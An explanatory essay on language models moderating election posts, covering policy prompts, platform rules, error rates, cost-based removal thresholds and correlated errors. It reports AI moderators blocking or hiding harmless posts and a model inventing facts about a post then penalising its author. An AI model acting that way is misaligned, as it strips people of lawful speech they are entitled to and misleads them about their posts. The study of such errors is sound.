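# Error costs when language models moderate election speech at scale

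## How do language models decide which election posts stay up?

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts a social media platform keeps, labels, hides or deletes under its published rules. The large platforms have relied on software for much of that work for years, since people cannot read everything that billions of users upload. The kind of software has changed since about 2023. A large language model, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT, can take a written rule and a post as input and output a judgement on whether the post breaks the rule. In an election campaign, these judgements cover claims about where and when to vote, jokes about candidates, recordings that may be fake, and accounts that may not belong to the politician they name.

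Public argument about "AI censorship" tends to confuse several causes of a post's disappearance that look identical to the person who posted it. A language model may have misjudged the post. Another automated system, such as a spam filter or a security check that locks accounts after an odd login, may have acted regardless of what the post said. Or a court or government may have ordered the platform to remove a post that its own rules allow. Only a misjudgement by the model is evidence of how well language models moderate.

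### One post, from upload to verdict

Suppose that five days before an election, someone uploads a picture of an official-looking notice with a caption telling one party's supporters that they can vote by text message this year.

The platform first compares an uploaded file's digital fingerprint with those of files it has already banned and scans the caption for listed words. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) liken these tools to "find and replace" in a word processor and note that small changes defeat them. Platforms still use them because they cost almost nothing. During Australia's 2023 referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament, a keyword filter at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, picked out posts containing "double vote" and "vote multiple times". The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, later agreed with Meta's removals.

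Classifiers come next. These are smaller machine-learning models that each look for one type of violation. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) report in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that classifiers are now the first line of moderation on almost all major platforms, while people mostly handle edge cases and appeals and label training data. A classifier can leave a post up, take it down or send it for review, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*.

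A post can also enter the review queue when a user reports it. User reports may matter more than they used to for election posts on Meta's apps, because the company has narrowed its proactive searching to illegal content and the most severe violations. Its examples are terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams, and do not include false claims about voting. In its plan for the American midterms, Meta (2026) promises to remove violating content "when we become aware of it", which leaves open how it becomes aware.

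Language models are increasingly replacing people as the final reviewers of posts. The model receives the post along with a policy prompt, which contains the written rule and instructions for applying it. The prompt that Palla and colleagues used in their own tests is typical in form. It opens by describing the model as "a helpful content moderation assistant", then lists each category of violation with a description. A constraint on the output limits the model's answer to one of the listed categories. Some prompts also include worked examples of posts that do and do not break the rule. Among ready-made moderation models, Neumann and colleagues mention Meta's Llama Guard, which marks text as safe or unsafe against a supplied list of hazards, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons over whatever policy a developer gives it and explains its decision.

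The model may give each post only a category, or it may give a score that estimates the probability of a violation. If it gives a score, somebody has to set a removal threshold, and the system removes posts that score above it.

Besides deleting a post, the platform can label it, send it to a human reviewer, leave it alone, or reduce its reach, as TikTok does when it makes a video ineligible for its main recommendation feed. Penalties may also apply to the account. YouTube's *Elections misinformation policies* provide for a warning at the first violation and possible termination of the channel after three strikes in 90 days. The text-message notice should be removed on almost any platform. If a comedian posts it with a caption that most readers would take as a joke, the outcome depends on what the prompt tells the model about jokes and on whether the model can recognise one.

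### When the rule is a prompt

An older classifier learns the rule it enforces only from labeled examples. Policy staff write guidelines, annotators use them to label large numbers of posts, and engineers train a model to predict those labels on new posts. If the platform then changes the rule, the old labels no longer reflect it, and relabeling the posts is often impractical.

A platform that uses a policy prompt can update its moderation by editing a sentence. If a rumour spread three days before the vote that immigration officers were waiting at polling stations, a classifier that had not been trained on it would need fresh examples and retraining, whereas the platform could add the rumour to a prompt that afternoon. This speed is the method's main attraction and matters in a campaign, though Neumann and colleagues point out that responsible drafting and testing take time too.

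Moderating posts with a prompted language model is somewhat more fragile than training a model on labelled examples. When there are thousands of examples, one annotator's misreading has little effect. A prompt has to convey everything the platform means in its wording, and the model may react to features of that wording that no policy writer would think important.

Palla and colleagues, who work at the music service Spotify, tested this on 2,115 requests for playlists that moderators had labelled by hand. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the same policy in several versions, some with altered punctuation, some with bullet points, some shorter, some wordier. Bullet points and sections gave the highest accuracy and the wordy version gave the lowest. (Adding real information, such as further facts and examples, did help on average, though unevenly across categories.)

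The more troubling result was that two prompts with about the same accuracy gave different verdicts on some of the same items, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. The repunctuated prompt was right 78.90% of the time and the concise one 78.97%, a difference well within chance. A platform could therefore tidy up its prompt in the last week of a campaign, see no change in overall accuracy, and still have changed which posts stay up.

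GPT-4o-mini is several generations old and playlist requests are not campaign posts, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models moderate election speech. The difficulty of assigning blame is more relevant. When a model wrongly removes a post, the fault may lie in the wording of the prompt, the model's interpretation of it, or an interaction between the two, and the policy writers, the engineers and the model's supplier each control only part of the system.

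The company that supplies a language model can also affect which election posts stay up. Neumann and colleagues describe a "prompt stack", in which the instructions of the company that built the model take priority over those of the company using it. A platform's rule may look firm, but it can be overridden by instructions that the platform may not control.

Human reviewers can discuss a hard case with a colleague, may know the local politics, and can be held to account for their decisions. Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should therefore only assist human decisions. That principle is attractive, but it leaves open what a platform should do with a queue that its reviewers cannot get through. Human judgment is not a perfect standard either. Annotators disagree about what a guideline means, which is one reason the older classifiers were imperfect.

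### The election rules now in force

Whatever the machinery, a verdict can be right or wrong only against a particular platform's rules, and these differ more than one might expect.

The platforms' policies are most alike on false voting information. Meta's *Misinformation* policy calls for removing false claims about the dates, places, times and methods of voting, who may vote, whether a vote will count and whether a candidate is running. It also calls for removing false or unverified claims that US immigration officers are at a voting location. YouTube removes content that aims to mislead voters about the time, place, means or eligibility requirements for voting, as well as false claims that a candidate is too young, lacks citizenship or is dead. The guidelines that TikTok (2024) released before the last US presidential election prohibit misinformation that may result in voter interference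 or disrupt the peaceful transfer of power, and make unverified election claims ineligible for the main feed. The civic integrity policy that X, formerly Twitter, published in August 2023 also bars posts that mislead people about how to vote, but its stated remedy is mainly a label.

Intimidation is harder to judge from a post alone. Meta's *Coordinating Harm and Promoting Crime* policy bans claims that voting will lead to arrest or deportation, calls for coordinated interference, and threats to watch voters or election officials when the post also uses menacing language. Meta lists all of these under rules that need "additional information and/or context to enforce". By Meta's own account, a model given only the text lacks some of the information it needs to decide. YouTube's equivalent rule covers incitement to obstruct voting, such as telling viewers to create long queues or start fights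 at polling places.

Rules on humour vary even within one company. Meta bans offers to buy or sell votes, except in "humorous or satirical contexts". Its list of banned false claims about voting has no such exception, although Meta accepts in the introduction to the same policy that people often say false things as jokes.

Platforms have different rules on impersonation and manipulated media. YouTube bars content intended to impersonate a candidate or party, while Meta says it removes impostor accounts that people report. YouTube may also remove doctored footage that poses a serious risk of egregious harm, such as a clip altered so that a candidate seems to quit the race. TikTok bars misleading AI-generated content about major civic events, according to MediaPost's *TikTok Takes Clearer Stance Against AI Misinformation*. Meta mostly labels manipulated media instead of removing it. Its policy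 provides for a notice on realistic altered media that creates a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter, if the post breaks no other rule.

Under that proviso, a fake video of a candidate withdrawing should come down because it would break Meta's rule about who is running. A fake recording of the same candidate insulting pensioners might do as much damage, but as the rules are written, it would usually get a label. Leaving it up with that label would not count as an error under the rules.

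Several of these rules are looser than they were in 2023. In June of that year YouTube changed how its policy applied to claims about past US elections. An older copy of YouTube's *Elections misinformation policies* still barred false claims that fraud had decided the 2021 German election or the Brazilian elections of 2014, 2018 and 2022, but the current text has no such category. The Star's *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025), citing training material reviewed by The New York Times, reports that in December 2024 YouTube told moderators to allow up to half of a video of public interest to break its rules, up from a quarter. CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation* reports that in September 2025 the company offered a way back to creators banned under its former election misinformation rules. In January 2025 Meta announced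 the end of professional fact-checking in the United States. It replaced the fact-checkers with Community Notes, which volunteers write and which appear only when contributors who usually disagree find a note helpful. X had already moved in that direction.

Loosening a rule changes what counts as an error. YouTube used to prohibit videos claiming that fraud decided Germany's 2021 election, but nothing in its current list of violations obviously covers them. If a platform drops a rule like this without updating the model's prompt, the model will keep removing posts that the new rules allow.

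### How far the handover has gone

Meta has disclosed the most. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" for enforcement across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on the outside firms that supply human reviewers. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identified the new tools as built on language models, a term the announcement does not use. Meta said it would deploy each system only after it consistently outperformed current methods, and that people would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts.

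heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report from June. The newspaper reported that language models had already replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review and were to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. Its sources put the savings in the billions of dollars and saw them as a way to help fund Meta's investments in AI. Meta denied that motive and pointed to quality, claiming that the models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers. Some employees thought the rollout was too fast. They said that the models still blocked or hid harmless posts and that the company lacked adequate measures of performance, which Meta also disputed.

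"Half" refers to the cases that would otherwise have gone to a person, not to all posts or all removals. Reviewers never see most posts, and older classifiers make many removals unaided. Neither the half figure nor the 90% figure is specific to elections, and the summaries don't name the content types expected to reach 90%. Election posts could be among the first to be moved to the models or among the last.

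The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* also notes that the models were trained partly on past decisions by Meta's human reviewers, so the distinction between prompted models and trained classifiers is less clear in practice than in theory. Staff have also been told to switch from Google's Gemini to Meta's own Muse Spark. Verdicts can be sensitive to small changes in a prompt, so replacing the whole model in an election year is a significant change.

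Other companies have said much less. Briefly's *TikTok Updates Community Guidelines to Address AI Misinformation* quotes TikTok as saying that automation finds and takes down over 85% of the content it removes for breaking its guidelines, but "automation" includes methods as simple as fingerprint matching, so the share handled by language models is unknown. The reading list compiled by Iyer and Hendrix (2024), in *Syllabus*, includes an OpenAI post of August 2023 on moderating with GPT-4 and a 2024 paper on scaling up language-model reviews of Google's advertisements. That paper concerns advertisements rather than ordinary YouTube videos, and it doesn't establish how much work the models do today. In 2026 Neumann and colleagues still described such models as "not yet widely independently deployed", citing cost, bias and weaker performance outside English. That may well be right for the industry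 as a whole, but the figures reported for Meta suggest that it is already out of date there.

### The Oversight Board's hopes and worries

Meta justifies the change partly by language coverage, saying the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. It also reports that in early tests the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and helped cut user reports of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. The impersonation result is somewhat relevant to fake candidate accounts, but the announcement does not address voting falsehoods, intimidation or political satire.

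The Oversight Board's four co-chairs cautiously welcomed the plan in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They thought it could reduce wrongful removals, give users better explanations and improve moderation in languages that platforms have neglected. They also hoped it would spare reviewers the worst material and catch violations at a scale that human review cannot reach.

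Their concerns bear directly on campaigns. They wrote that AI systems "still struggle with the nuances of sarcasm, humor and coded language", which people often use when talking about politicians. They also warned of built-in bias and of hallucination, where a model states something untrue with confidence. A model that invents a fact about a post may then penalize the person who wrote it. They doubted that safeguards would keep pace with fast-breaking crises, and they were uneasy about models deciding what speech stays up without human rights considerations at their core. They asked for regular audits based on actual performance, and for Meta to publish its test results.

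By October the Oversight Board had seen more of Meta's system. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), it disclosed that it had been given confidential early access and would draw on the experience in guidance for the whole industry. In the same notice, it invited the public to comment on how the models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, and how the systems should be tested. These are sensible questions, but voters might have hoped that such basic matters would be settled before the models took over half the queue.

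### Names for the errors

Claims about accuracy are hard to interpret because "mistake" can mean different things and an error rate can have different denominators. In an invented example, 1,000 of 100,000 posts break a rule. The system removes 900 of those, along with 990 of the 99,000 posts that the rule allows.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False removal | Action against a post or account that the platform's own rules allow | 990 posts |
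| Missed violation | A post that breaks the rules and stays up without the action they prescribe | 100 posts |
| Base rate | Share of all posts examined that break the rule | 1,000 of 100,000, or 1% |
| Recall | Share of all violating posts that the system caught | 900 of 1,000, or 90% |
| Precision | Share of removals that were correct | 900 of 1,890, or about 48% |
| False-removal rate | Share of all permitted posts that the system removed | 990 of 99,000, or 1% |

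The 990 posts this system wrongly removes are only 1% of legitimate posts but more than half of all its removals, so a company could truthfully advertise the first figure while a critic cites the second. The figures differ so much because violations are rare. Permitted posts are so numerous that wrongly removing 1% of them produces more removals than correctly removing nearly all the violations. When Meta reports a 60% drop in "the rate of mistakes", it does not say which of these rates it means.

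Every figure in the table also depends on a reference label, the answer that testers treat as correct, usually because trained people chose it. A post that gives the wrong polling date is easy to label, but two trained people may label a joke about a wrong date differently. Whether the model's answer counts as right then depends on who labelled the post.

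## What does each kind of mistake cost, and when should a post be removed?

Even if every tester agreed on which posts break the rules, a platform would still have to choose which mistake it would rather make. Lowering the removal threshold catches more forgeries but also removes more jokes and honest complaints. The sensible threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does, and that harm falls mostly on people who don't set the threshold.

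### The cost of a false removal

Suppose a nurse posts, a week before a local election, that the mayor closed a clinic after promising to keep it open, and the platform wrongly removes the post. The nurse loses the chance to tell voters before the election, and may lose the account if penalties add up. Readers lose a fact that might have affected their vote, and the mayor's challenger loses a good argument. Other hospital staff who hear about the removal may decide not to post.

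Nobody knows the total harm from wrongful removals. *Why There Is No Due Process Online* (2019), a legal blog post, conceded that academics could not yet measure it. They could point to little more than the gap between the number of wrongful removals on a platform and the extremely low rate at which its users complain, which makes complaints a poor guide to the harm.

There is more research on how people behave after a removal, though it rarely separates wrongful removals from deserved ones. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) followed 9.3 million Reddit users through 11.8 million moderation events between 2021 and 2025. They counted a user as self-censoring when posting fell much further than it normally does from month to month. Self-censorship was lowest after a bot had acted, higher after an individual human moderator had acted, and highest after a notice from a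 moderation team's shared account. This is mildly encouraging for automation, but the study is observational, and it identified bots by looking for "bot" or "auto" in the username. A script that enforces rules about post titles could count as a bot by that method, though it is not much like a language model that rejects a political complaint.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, 2022) uses a stronger design. It covers 412 million Facebook comments and compares those that scored just above the threshold at which Facebook's system intervened with those that scored just below it, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. Deletion reduced rule-breaking by the affected users for longer than it reduced their commenting. On this evidence, a single automated deletion doesn't usually drive people off the platform.

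Alsup (2026), in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, describes similar results from Reddit, where users broke fewer rules and wrote better posts after moderators removed their posts. This effect is good when the removal was right, but if people learn from removals, they presumably learn from mistaken ones too. The nurse would conclude that criticising the mayor is against the rules.

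Moderation may also silence people whose own posts were never removed. In *Spiral of Silence*, Bao and Liu (2025) built a mathematical model of a platform that removes only toxic posts and treats both political camps alike. Civil posts then reach more readers. This mostly brings more approval to members of the larger camp, but members of the smaller camp meet more hostility, and some of them stop posting. The effect appears when the camps are very unequal in size and dislike each other strongly, as in many electoral districts. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that a rule applied equally to both camps can silence one more than the other, even when no post is wrongly removed.

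Lawful political speech can also disappear when enforcement of other rules gets stricter. McRae (2025) studied a 2022 change to Google's app store policy that pushed some smaller social networks to moderate threats and misinformation more strictly. Across 28 million posts, threats fell sharply on the affected platforms, but so did lawful but politically sensitive material, some of it about elections.

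### The cost of a missed violation

In January 2024, some 20,000 New Hampshire residents received a phone call in a fake Joe Biden voice encouraging them to skip the state's primary. A similar clip posted on social media would do the same kinds of damage. Voters who believe it may stay home, and the person impersonated has to take time from campaigning to deny it. A forgery about the count, such as a fabricated video of ballot stuffing, also gives the losing side another reason to reject the result.

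*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) is the best-known test of how well such forgeries deceive people. A deepfake is video or audio in which AI has altered or synthesised a person's face, body or voice. The political scientists ran two survey experiments with 5,724 Americans in late 2020, described by Lucas's university, WashU, in *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. Participants scrolled through a news feed of real stories about the Democratic primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, as audio, as text or as a comedy skit. Other feeds added an ordinary attack ad or nothing.

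The fake video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, about the same as the audio (44%) and the text (42%). It also lowered people's opinion of Warren, but not significantly more than the other fakes or even the attack ad did.

This research is less reassuring than headlines about it have tended to suggest, because two in five people believed in a scandal that never happened. But the result does undermine the idea that video needs its own rule. A forged letter from the electoral commission deserves as much of a moderator's attention as a forged video of a speech. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate*, likewise note that deepfakes may spread distrust and confusion without being more persuasive than false text, and that evidence on both their persuasiveness and prevalence is scarce.

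The 42% figure warrants caution. The clips date from 2020, and the tools for making them have improved greatly since then. The experiments measured beliefs and feelings rather than votes, and they did not test false voting instructions, which can cause harm without changing anyone's opinion of a candidate.

The second experiment asked the same people to pick out the deepfakes among eight news clips. Mundane fakes were the hardest to spot. Some 89% identified a fake of Donald Trump announcing his resignation, but only 21% identified a short one of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about tax. People also disbelieved real footage that embarrassed their own side. Only 20% of Democrats, compared with 50% of Republicans, accepted a genuine recording of Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with Russia's president.

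That readiness to disbelieve is useful to politicians. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage guilty people gain once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, report that public figures across the political spectrum can win support by falsely calling a real scandal fake. The tactic worked less well against video than against written reports. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes an attempt in Sudan, where a public figure named Ardol responded to a circulating recording by saying that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice.

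Both kinds of mistake add to the liar's dividend, the benefit politicians get from being able to dismiss authentic recordings as fake. Forgeries that stay up make that excuse more plausible, and when a platform removes an authentic recording as a fake, it gives the politician the excuse directly.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a model estimates that a post breaks the rules with probability *p*. Call the cost of a false removal C_wrong and the cost of a missed violation C_miss, and assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If the platform removes the post, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_wrong. If it leaves the post up, the expected cost is *p* × C_miss. Removal is the cheaper choice when

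(1 − *p*) × C_wrong < *p* × C_miss

which rearranges to

*p* > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

This is a special case of the principle in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false removal is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. A post with a 70% chance of being a forgery should then stay up, because removing it has an expected cost of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, compared with 0.7 for leaving it up.

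The threshold for removing a post depends only on the ratio of the two costs, which differs a great deal between kinds of post. Chiao and Harel (2023), in *Content Moderation Online*, give the example of posts that encourage someone to commit suicide. Missing such a post could be fatal, and a mistaken removal loses little of value, so the threshold should be low. In their opposite case, which is closer to an election, governments tend to call their opponents' speech "disinformation". There, they argue, letting officials censor embarrassing speech very likely does far more harm than the real disinformation that gets through.

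The ratio also changes as the vote approaches. Six weeks before the vote, election officials have time to correct a false notice about polling places. On the eve of the vote they don't, so C_miss is higher. C_wrong is also higher, because an appeal is unlikely to finish in time. The costs in this table are invented, but they show how differently costs can change for two kinds of post.

| Post | Time | C_wrong | C_miss | Threshold |
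|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice giving a wrong polling place | Six weeks before | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Notice giving a wrong polling place | Day before | 8 | 24 | 0.25 |
| Notice giving a wrong polling place | Day after | 4 | Almost 0 | Almost 1 |
| Disputed recording of a candidate | Six weeks before | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Disputed recording of a candidate | Day before | 12 | 3 | 0.80 |

A platform that used a single "election mode" to lower every threshold in the last week would handle the notice correctly but not the recording. When weighing a miss, the platform should also count only the harm that removal can still prevent. If most voters have already seen a forgery and its correction, deleting it prevents little further harm.

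All of this assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the posts it scores at 0.9 really do break the rules. Suppose that only 60% do. If false removals are four times as costly as misses, the platform removes these posts because 0.9 is above the threshold of 0.8, at an expected cost of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 per post. Leaving them up would have cost 0.6. If the model is underconfident instead, the platform leaves up forgeries that it should have removed.

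The platform can fix this by taking recent posts that people have checked, grouping them by the model's score, and replacing each score with the share of posts in that group that broke the rules. It has to keep doing this because a change to the prompt, the model, or the mix of posts can alter how scores relate to actual violations. The effect of a change in the mix of posts can be very large.

### Ten million posts

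Suppose a platform examines 10 million election posts, of which 0.1%, or 10,000, are forgeries. Its model has a recall of 90% and a false-removal rate of 1%. The model correctly removes 9,000 forgeries, but it also removes 1% of the 9,990,000 permitted posts, or 99,900. Precision is therefore 9,000 out of 108,900, or about 8%, which means more than nine in ten removals are mistakes.

Cutting the false-removal rate to 0.1% reduces false removals to 9,990 and raises precision to about 47%, so most removals would still be wrong. The last column of the next table gives the total cost, counting each missed forgery as 1 and each false removal as 4.

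| False-removal rate | Correct removals | False removals | Precision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 99,900 | 8% | 400,600 |
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% | 40,960 |
| About 0.02% | 9,000 | About 2,250 | 80% | About 10,000 |
| No removals at all | 0 | 0 | n/a | 10,000 |

With these weights, the system is worth running only if it wrongly removes fewer than about one permitted post in 4,400. If a missed forgery is instead considered four times as bad as a false removal, the system with a 0.1% false-removal rate is well worth running, but the one with a 1% rate still isn't.

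A system with a threshold of 0.8 can have a precision of only 8% if its scores are poorly calibrated for the platform. If they were well calibrated, at least 80% of the posts above the threshold would be violations. The usual cause is a test set that doesn't resemble the platform. Suppose developers calibrate a model on a collection that is half forgeries. A score of 0.9 there means that the post is nine times as likely to be a forgery as not. On the platform, where honest posts outnumber forgeries by 999 to 1, the same evidence gives a probability of under 1%.

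Platforms can raise precision by sending the model only posts that users, or filters that cost less to run, have already flagged. If a queue of 200,000 posts contains 8,000 forgeries, a model with 90% recall and a 1% false-removal rate reaches a precision of about 79%. That 1% rate is probably too low, because the honest posts in such a queue are the ones that look suspicious. If the model wrongly removes 5% of them, precision drops to 43%. Narrowing the search to AI-made material does not solve the problem either. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* that deceptive deepfakes are only a fraction of the political deepfakes in circulation.

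### When every mistake is the same mistake

Counting errors one by one doesn't show whether they fall on the same message, which matters more once a single model makes most of the decisions. Suppose 1,000 people post the nurse's complaint about the clinic, each in their own words. A team of reviewers who each make random mistakes on 1% of permitted posts will remove about ten of these posts, and almost certainly fewer than 25. Anyone in town can still read the complaint in the posts that remain.

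If one model with one policy prompt handles every post and misreads this complaint as a false claim about a public service, it can remove all 1,000 posts. A model that makes this kind of mistake on one theme in a hundred has the same 1% false-removal rate as the reviewers, so a report that gives only the average would not distinguish between them.

The threshold formula assigns a fixed cost to each wrongly removed post, regardless of what else has been removed. That is roughly right for scattered errors. But when errors are correlated, the formula sets the threshold too low, because the last remaining post on a subject is worth far more to voters than one of a thousand. The philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn thought it mattered more that "everything worth saying shall be said" than that every person gets to speak. Scattered errors mostly meet that standard, but correlated errors can fail it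 completely by removing every post that makes a particular point.

*The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz, 2024) analyses 5 million political tweets from a representative sample of American accounts. Each tweet was converted into a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together, so that the researchers could measure how the overall distribution shifted when tweets were removed. Removing tweets at random left it essentially unchanged. Removing those with a toxicity score above 0.8, a commonly used cut-off, shifted it about as much as deleting 4 of the 67 topics. The shift remained after the measurements were adjusted to ignore toxic wording, which suggests that certain subjects were disappearing along with the insults. The removals followed toxicity scores rather than election rules, and many would not count as errors, but the contrast with random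 removal is what one would expect if patterned errors do more damage than scattered ones.

People don't always err independently either, since reviewers who follow the same bad guideline make the same mistake. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a Historic Election Year* (2024) recounts that Meta had removed large amounts of content containing "death to Khamenei", a slogan of Iranian protesters, because the company read the rhetorical phrase as a threat. A platform that notices a correlated error has the advantage of being able to fix every case with one edit. But it may not notice, because people who never see a removed post are unlikely to report it missing.

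### Labels and reduced reach

Milder measures, such as a label or reduced reach, do less harm than removal when used by mistake, but they also prevent less harm when used correctly. Suppose again that a false removal costs 4 and a miss costs 1, and that wrongly labelling an honest post costs 0.5 and a label prevents 40% of a forgery's harm. To minimize expected cost, the platform should do nothing when the probability that a post is a forgery is below about 0.56, label the post between 0.56 and 0.85, and remove it above 0.85.

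With a label available, the platform removes somewhat fewer posts than it did when the threshold was 0.8. It also labels many posts that it would otherwise have left alone, which penalizes those speakers, though less than removal would.

Some evidence suggests that labels work. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) reports that labels help, though how much depends on the viewer's feelings about the politician. The experiment in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025) found that journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm from deepfakes. The Oversight Board has urged companies to label AI-generated content rather than remove it, unless it breaks another rule. The Board also let an altered video of President Biden stay up, reasoning that falsehood alone cannot justify restricting speech.

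The worst labeling error is marking an authentic recording as fake, because the post stays visible with the platform's verdict attached. A politician caught on tape may benefit more from that false label than from the post's deletion.

A different drawback of reduced reach is that the speaker may not know about it. A post that reaches 50 people instead of 5,000 looks to its author like a post that nobody liked. The Oversight Board has stressed that users need a way to appeal when Meta demotes a post after a fact-checker's rating, but they can hardly appeal if nobody tells them about the demotion. Hiding may also do little to change behaviour. In Horta Ribeiro's study of Facebook comments, the effects of hiding were small and statistically insignificant.

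Habibi and colleagues suggest having a language model rewrite toxic posts in civil language instead of deleting them. In their tests, this preserved more of the debate than deletion did. Rewriting might help with insults, but a forged polling notice contains nothing to preserve. Many voters would also rather lose a post than find a platform's words under their name.

### Can speech be weighed at all?

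Many people will find this arithmetic distasteful. On a view associated with the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, ordinary gains in welfare cannot override a right, so weighing the right against them already denies it. The American judge Antonin Scalia objected to balancing tests in law for a different reason, which was that competing interests have no common unit. He compared weighing them to asking whether a line is as long as a rock is heavy.

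Douek (2021) gives the fullest reply in *Governing Online Speech*. Facebook acted on over 105 million pieces of content in the last quarter of 2020, not counting spam and fake accounts. No procedure gets that many decisions right, so every rule produces mistakes in both directions, and platforms that refuse to choose between them still make the choice implicitly. When Facebook banned advertisements for medical masks early in the pandemic, its systems blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for hospitals while scammers' advertisements kept running. Platforms had sent their human reviewers home and warned that automation would remove more innocent posts. Douek regards this as an unusually candid acceptance of mistakes that platforms accept all the time. Facebook's policy staff were already testing draft rules on samples of posts to see how many false removals each would cause.

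Douek combines this argument from probability with one from proportionality, the principle that a restriction on a right needs a stronger justification the more severe it is. Proportionality doesn't determine how much speech is worth, so a platform can give it great weight. It also requires the least restrictive effective measure, which is often a label. Douek concedes to critics that platforms have no public mandate to do this weighing and no special skill at it, and that talk of inevitable error can excuse negligence. In 2020, for example, Mark Zuckerberg called Facebook's failure to remove a militia's event page in Kenosha, Wisconsin, an "operational mistake", although users had reported the event 455 times, two-thirds of all event reports that day.

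International human rights law offers a more disciplined way to weigh these costs. Under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a restriction on expression must follow a clear rule set out in advance (legality), be needed to protect something on a short list that includes public order and other people's rights (necessity), and go no further than that protection requires (proportionality). The treaty binds states, while companies have a weaker responsibility under UN principles. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025) applies these tests to moderation by language models and observes that automated systems often lack the transparency needed to show that they meet them.

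These tests limit the threshold rule without replacing it. If a platform cannot name the harm a post would do, C_miss is zero and the post stays up, however certain the model is that it's false. If a label would prevent the harm, the platform may not remove the post. A vague policy prompt fails the tests regardless of the calculation. Chiao and Harel reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They think prevention suits narrowly defined, high-stakes speech about which norms are stable and widely shared. That description fits a false polling date but not inflammatory political speech, and they argue that breaking a norm in public can be valuable because it forces people to reconsider the norm.

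Scholars also disagree about how much the individual case should matter. In a later article, *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek argues that reviewing decisions post by post produces "accountability theatre" and that regulators should oversee the system as a whole. Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, replies that individual decisions are part of the system, and that treating the two approaches as alternatives endangers procedural protections users have only recently won. Griffin (2023), in *Rethinking rights in social media governance*, worries that a framework built on individual rights handles collective problems, such as discriminatory moderation, badly. Klonick seems right about the nurse, who is owed an explanation whatever the average error rate. Correlated error illustrates Griffin's point, because the loss of a whole theme is larger than the sum of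 the individual complaints.

Scalia's objection still applies to anyone who claims to have measured the ratio of C_wrong to C_miss. A ratio of four to one is a political judgement, and people will disagree about it. But they can judge whether a system is worth running without agreeing on an exact ratio. The system with a 1% false-removal rate makes about 11 false removals for every forgery it catches, so it is worth running only if one missed forgery is at least 11 times as bad as one wrongly removed post. If a platform published its error rates, voters could decide for themselves whether that is true.

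## How accurate are language models as moderators?

Meta says its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers, which is the closest it has come to publishing an error rate for them. It also says the models find 10% more actual violations, a figure The Decoder relayed from the Financial Times. In November, Meta repeated both figures as the result of its "latest tests".

Meta leaves out most of the information needed to interpret the comparison. It doesn't give the human error rate, and 13% fewer mistakes means something quite different if people are wrong 2% of the time or 20%. It also doesn't say which rules and languages the tests covered, who decided the right answers, or which kind of mistake it counted.

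Suppose 10% of the removals made by human moderators are wrong, and language models reduce that rate by 13%, to 8.7%. If people remove 1 million posts, 100,000 of those removals are mistakes. If the models remove 1.2 million, 104,400 are mistakes, so more permitted posts are removed even though the error rate is lower.

The number of mistakes would rise only if removals grew by more than about 15%, and Meta's other figure suggests they would grow less. With 10% more correct removals and 8.7% of all removals wrong, total removals would grow by about 8% and mistakes would fall to roughly 94,000. This small improvement could disappear if cheaper review led Meta to check many more posts.

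According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deploying it. If the 13% figure comes from such a comparison, it probably means that the models agree with the most experienced reviewers more often than ordinary reviewers do. None of the detailed results in that document concerns elections.

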